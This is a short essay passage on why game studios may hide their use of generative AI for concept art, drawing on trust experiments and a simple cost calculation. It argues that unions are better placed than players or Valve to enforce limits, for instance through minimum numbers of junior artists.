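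Few studios will disclose AI use if doing so costs them sales. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, which Bazzaz and Cooper summarise, people had less trust in those who admitted using AI than in those who didn't, but they reacted even more strongly when someone else exposed it. If admitting to AI cost a studio 5% of its sales and exposure cost 20%, hiding it would pay when the chance of exposure was below a quarter. For art in the finished game, the chance may well be higher, because thousands of players are looking for signs of AI such as extra fingers. For sketches deleted two years earlier, it's close to zero unless a member of staff speaks out.

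This makes any limit on AI concept art hard to enforce from outside. Unions have members inside studios who know how the early images were made, while players and Valve don't know. Unions could also bargain over something easier to check than AI use, such as a minimum number of junior artists on each project. A studio could then generate as many placeholders as it liked without eliminating entry-level jobs.
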